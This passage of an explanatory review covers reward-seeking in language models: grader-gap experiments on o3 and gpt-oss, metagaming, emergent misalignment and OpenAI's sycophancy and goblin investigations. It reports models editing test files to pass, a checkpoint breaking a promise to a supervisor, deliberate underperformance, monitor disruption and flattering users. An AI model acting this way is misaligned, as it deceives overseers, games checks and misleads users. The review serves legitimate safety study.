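If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it cancels out of the gap. A negative gap means the opposing party has more influence.

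For averages over many tasks, the paper replaces each rate $p$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rise from 50% to 91% and a rise from 98% to 99.8% both multiply the odds by about ten, although the first is a gain of 41 percentage points and the second is less than 2.

The tests covered the use of comprehensions, the choice of quotation marks and the style of error handling, none of which has a right answer. They set the grader's preferences against those of language model users and OpenAI's leadership, and against the requirements of an invented EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because it should have little influence on a model's choices.

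### Checking the measure on models with known aims

The measure would be useless if it always pointed to the grader, so Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

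The results for the user-pleasing version were less convincing. On the other three sets of tasks, it sided slightly with the grader over users on average. The researchers blame weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, since the version had moved towards users compared with the original. But the result suggests we should trust changes in the gap between versions of a model more than the size of any single gap.

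Two models from outside the team provided a better check. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files. The table shows grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Opponent | Gap before hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 points | 83 points |
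| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 points | 7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models followed the grader's taste in list-building. Without using this measure, Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b had picked up hacking more strongly than Kimi had. Kimi's increase didn't appear on every set of tasks. On one set that required breaking a promise, its gaps were smaller or negative, with wide uncertainty.

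### The grader gap during o3's training

The researchers then measured four checkpoints from a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two opposite worlds, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

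Averaged over those tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against every opponent. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed flat or changed much less. This makes a general increase in responsiveness to documents a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap between them however well it absorbed the documents. The researchers also examined longer reasoning and several other explanations, and judged none adequate.

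The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise-breaking task. It was smaller and less certain on coding problems with an ethical dilemma and on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent.

A preference for one kind of loop is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. In this test, the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted editing tool, and can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. We can calculate the last two columns from the reported rates.

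| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents had little effect on that copy. The other copy changed much more. It mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents portrayed OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task done. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking, perhaps because they made promise-keeping more prominent.

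In a transcript the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would probably decide its grade, made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

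These results are hard to reconcile with the view that training leaves only fixed habits, since a fixed habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader. They don't show whether reward is the policy's ultimate goal, because a policy that values approval for its own sake would produce the same gap as one that seeks approval to avoid modification. The researchers also compared only the parties they included, and another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, could affect the policy more than any of them.

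The results come from one training run, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model receives. The tasks were mostly short and simple. The documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the team had to revise its documents and training settings extensively before the method worked reliably. A gap of zero on a new model might therefore mean only that the documents hadn't had their intended effect. Random variation is less of a concern, because when the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

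### Models that reason about how they are graded

Four months earlier, in a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same kind of training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is given. For example, a model metagames if it reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its workaround when nobody has mentioned them.

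Metagaming became more common during training, on tests of alignment as well as capability. On the alignment tests, the model explicitly remarked that the scenario might be an alignment test in 2% of samples at first and 20.6% later, although it had not trained on such tasks. Metagaming also increased on a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

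Safety training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, the share of samples with metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% in the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released model. On a test that gives a model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the report-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the report-falsification test stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

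Critics object to this definition of metagaming. If a user asks for code and will obviously test it, thinking about the tests is part of doing the job well. Whether grading is "outside" the scenario depends on what the scenario's author intended, which the model can only infer from the text. Under the definition, even reasoning about whether to consider the grader counts as metagaming.

This is a fair criticism of the word, and it limits what we can infer about motives from counting metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say themselves that metagaming is not harmful on its own. But some examples matter however we define the term. If a model refrains from cheating only because a monitor might notice, it matters a great deal whether a monitor is there. The experiment with opposite beliefs also avoids the problem, because it measures changes in behaviour without classifying thoughts.

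A model's written reasoning can hide reward-seeking as well as exaggerate it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is evidence that the representation played a causal role. A transcript alone can't provide that evidence.

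Critics also argue that a policy that treated every request as an exam would keep looking for answer keys that don't exist, and many people who use current models for ordinary programming don't see this. Perhaps models pursue reward mainly where a task looks graded, with a clear goal, a visible score and no person to talk to. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

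The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal and confounded. People who leave agents running alone for hours report far more shortcuts than people who check in often, but long unsupervised runs also resemble training tasks more closely. A useful experiment would vary these features separately by giving the same task with and without a displayed score, and with and without a person who replies.

### From learned hacking to other misconduct

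A policy that learns to cheat on coding tests may learn only that trick or something more general. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys earlier work in which researchers trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks. The models then found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, and in some cases misbehaved in ways unrelated to any score.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in other settings. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour leads to misconduct elsewhere. One explanation is that a model that is rewarded for cheating, even though it knows its developers don't want it to cheat, learns to treat the grader's approval as separate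 from doing the task, and that this lesson applies well beyond coding.

The explanation suggests a counterintuitive remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting. A hack then no longer goes against what the developers appear to want, so rewarding it is less likely to teach the model to disregard their wishes in general. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partly effective and cite later evidence that unwanted generalisation can remain. Inoculation prompting also does not reduce the reward for hacking.

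*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether developers could supply the same context through synthetic documents instead of a prompt. The documents seemed to implant the belief. By the end of training, models in both groups were hacking in nearly 100% of episodes, but the models trained on the documents were more misaligned on every evaluation. They also learned to hack faster, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

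The documents alone may have caused some of the misalignment, because these models already showed some before reinforcement learning, on a test of whether they would disrupt a monitor. But hacking added substantially to it, since models that were given the same documents and then trained in a more robust environment were less misaligned than the models that hacked.

*Shallow Beliefs* also bears on the July experiment, which implanted beliefs the same way. A model can apparently repeat and apply a claim from synthetic documents without the claim having the effect it would have in a prompt. This makes a small grader gap harder to interpret. Large gaps are less of a problem because the documents clearly changed what the models did in those cases.

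Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the late o3 checkpoint two of the evaluations from Anthropic's study and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The two results are compatible, because they observed very little successful hacking during that part of o3's training. The o3 result suggests that a model can reason more and more about its graders, and even break promises to satisfy them, without becoming generally malicious. A developer who tests only for broad malice could therefore miss reward-seeking.

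### What a tester can infer

A tester who wants to know whether a policy follows the user's intention or seeks reward learns very little from good behaviour under obvious grading, because either kind of policy is likely to behave well there. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only to the extent that it is more probable under one than the other. If both kinds of policy behave well in 98% of graded episodes, a thousand good episodes leave the tester exactly as unsure as before. Bad behaviour is more informative, but training against it may not help much, because a reward-seeker can learn that this particular test rewards honesty and behave as before elsewhere.

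Changing a model's beliefs about the grader gives better evidence. If its behaviour changes a lot, those beliefs affect what it does on the tasks tested. A small change has several possible causes, so testers should first ask the model directly which party prefers what, then check whether it ever uses this knowledge during the tasks. Even if the true effect is zero, the model could be acting on good intentions or on habit, because neither responds to the grader. To tell these apart, testers can change what the user wants. A policy that follows the user's intention should adapt, while a habit will tend to persist even after the user explains why it is unhelpful.

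Tests without grading are potentially the most informative, but only if the model expects no grading. Suppose a policy that follows the user's intention behaves well in 98% of episodes, whether or not it expects grading, while a reward-seeker behaves well in 98% of episodes where it expects grading and 70% where it doesn't. If both policies expect no grading, twenty good episodes out of twenty are about 840 times as likely from the intention-following policy as from the reward-seeker. If the reward-seeker suspects hidden grading in nine of every ten episodes, it behaves well 95.2% of the time overall, and the same result is only 1.8 times as likely from the intention-following policy.

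Redwood proposes "honest tests" to check directly what a policy is pursuing. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A policy that cares only about reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knows that developers may then decide not to deploy it. But the model may not believe the offer, and a policy that wants to stay in use would decline because accepting could prevent its deployment. Declining is therefore some evidence that a model isn't seeking only reward on the current episode, but little evidence about whether it is another kind of fitness-seeker.

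The same problem affects any test that developers later train against. A model penalized for accepting such an offer may learn to reject similar offers while still pursuing reward. Redwood recommends keeping some high-quality oversight out of training so that developers have at least one measurement the policy has had no opportunity to learn.

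## Tracing an unwanted habit in a released model to a reward signal

Users can notice a model's bad habits long before its developer can explain them. The developer then has to search many reward terms, datasets and prompts for the cause. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations. One concerns a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. The other concerns a habit of mentioning goblins that grew across several GPT-5 models.

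### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects other examples, some of them more serious, such as praise for a user who had stopped taking medication.

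Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the response, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

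Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift, since users, like the labellers in preference datasets, sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal or give any weights, but the target formula shows how several harmless-looking changes could have this effect. Suppose β is 0.1, a candid response and a flattering one are equally likely under the reference policy, and the candid one scores 0.5 higher. Three changes then each move the score gap 0.2 towards flattery.

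| Changes included | Candid response's lead | Flattering responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.3 | 4.7% |
| Two | 0.1 | 27% |
| Three | −0.1 | 73% |

A team testing each change separately would never see flattery rise above 5%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI often tested small changes separately before combining them. It also evaluated the combined model, so it had another chance to catch the problem.

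### Why the update passed its tests

The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test chat performance, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

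OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the update with those of other users. The results looked good, but the test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among its A/B test measures, so a policy that had learned to earn approval would do well in the test for the same reason it had in training. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, user reactions also helped select this version from a handful of candidates. People preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

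Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The newspaper reports that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI already had a good idea that it was missing a test for sycophancy.

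The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

### What OpenAI changed, and what remained uncertain

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates.

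These measures mainly help to catch a bad model before release. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more about training. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

When training its next main model, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

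The comparison used the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April mistake. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader used in training also produced these measurements. If it did, the figures would miss any flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

A ratings signal introduced in April can't fully explain the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI also said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings to train its models, so the April change may have been in how it used them.

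The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Restoring the old model couldn't separate these causes because it reversed all the training changes at once.

Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had already asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what OpenAI would have learned from a sycophancy test if it had run one. The question is fair because a test of factual agreement could easily miss encouragement of an impulsive decision.

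### The goblin audit

The goblin habit developed more slowly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

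Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they occurred. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, called Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. The prompt could explain part of this difference, but the rise from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect its personality training.

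The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Using the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story is likely to produce goblins whatever the reward. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

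The 76.2% figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference could matter if β was small. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it checked. If there were 21, the fewest that could give 76.2%, and each was equally likely to show higher or lower scores, a majority this large would occur about 1% of the time.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the word started in 1% of Nerdy samples and 0.01% of the others, both rates might triple. The similar increases suggest that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other prompts, which is plausible because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. But another change during training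 could have raised both rates.

Reused training data could then spread the habit. Rewarding playful outputs made goblins more common in rollouts, and supervised fine-tuning on model-generated rollouts taught the model to imitate them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Finding the words in the data supports this explanation but doesn't show how much of the habit came from fine-tuning.

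OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after the retirement, but OpenAI attributes this to users no longer getting the Nerdy personality, so it doesn't show that retraining worked. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

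As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction. The instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to bring back the goblin mentions.

### Did the reward favour goblins or playfulness?

OpenAI says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But its description of the feedback loop begins with a reward for playful style, with creatures appearing in some of the rewarded examples. The two accounts describe different faults. If the grader gave higher scores specifically for creatures, correcting those scores should solve the problem. If it gave higher scores for playfulness, and goblins happened to appear in some of the playful examples, the same reward could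 establish another tic.

Developers could test whether the grader rewards the creature word or the playful tone by editing the outputs. They could replace "a little goblin in the code" with "a little fault in the code", then with an equally playful phrase that mentions no creature, and score all three versions. If the score drops only for the plain version, the grader is rewarding playfulness. OpenAI reports comparing outputs the model had already produced, which may have differed in many ways besides the word.

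*How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, a personal blog post by Bogdanovici, predicts that a model prevented from mentioning goblins will develop another stylistic marker. The post offers no experiment to support this, but it correctly points out that OpenAI's published evidence gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals and doesn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data.

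Personality training can also change more than vocabulary. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to be warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10–30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have consequences, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. A team that finds a harmless tic after personality training should therefore also check the model's accuracy and how often it agrees with users' false beliefs.

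### A procedure for other habits

The goblin audit provides most of a general method, and the GPT-4o case shows why the method also needs controlled retraining.

1. Measure how often the habit occurs per response, broken down by model version, system prompt, personality, task and language. A sharp concentration narrows the search, though it may reflect the prompt instead of the reward.
2. Collect rollouts for the same prompts with and without the habit, and compare their scores on each reward term separately. Edited pairs help to check whether the grader responds to the habit itself.
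3. Track the habit across training checkpoints, including on prompts where the suspected term never applied. Growth there suggests that the habit has spread, or that the term isn't the only cause.
4. Retrain from a checkpoint before the habit appeared, once with the term and once without it, keeping everything else the same.
5. Search stored rollouts, fine-tuning examples and preference data for the habit before using them again. Otherwise, a later model can learn it even after the developer has removed the reward.

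For the score comparison, the average difference on term $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar s_k(x,\text{with habit}) - \bar s_k(x,\text{without habit})\big]$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the mean score of the outputs of each kind for prompt $x$. The term's contribution to the total reward is $w_k\Delta_k$. Suppose outputs with the habit score 0.4 higher on a style term with weight 0.3, and 0.02 lower on a correctness term with weight 1. The style term adds 0.12 and the correctness term subtracts 0.02, leaving a net gain of 0.10. At β = 0.05, that gain multiplies the odds of an output with the habit by $e^2$, or about 7.

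If there are many reward terms, developers can use a language model to decide which to examine first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to rate each value in a judge's instructions from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to make a policy sycophantic if the judge gave it too much weight. They also asked it to explain the mechanism and say whether a response could satisfy the value without being sycophantic. These ratings are predictions, so developers still need to compare actual scores.

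Retraining is the most expensive step, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a full run that removed only the suspect term. Removing one term may not be enough to find the cause when several changes act together. In the GPT-4o illustration, removing any one of the three changes cuts flattery from 73% to 27%. An investigator who removed only one of them, whether the ratings signal or the memory change, would conclude that it was the main cause. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight runs. Using small models may make this affordable, but the results could differ at full size.

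The last step is also much easier for goblins than for flattery. A program can search for the word "goblin", although a filter that also removed every example mentioning frogs would discard many good ones. Finding flattery requires a judge, and people to read a sample of the examples it passes.

Outsiders can measure a habit in a released model but can't compare its reward scores or repeat its training, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If the assessors can see rollouts and individual reward scores, they could check explanations like the one OpenAI gave for the goblin habit.
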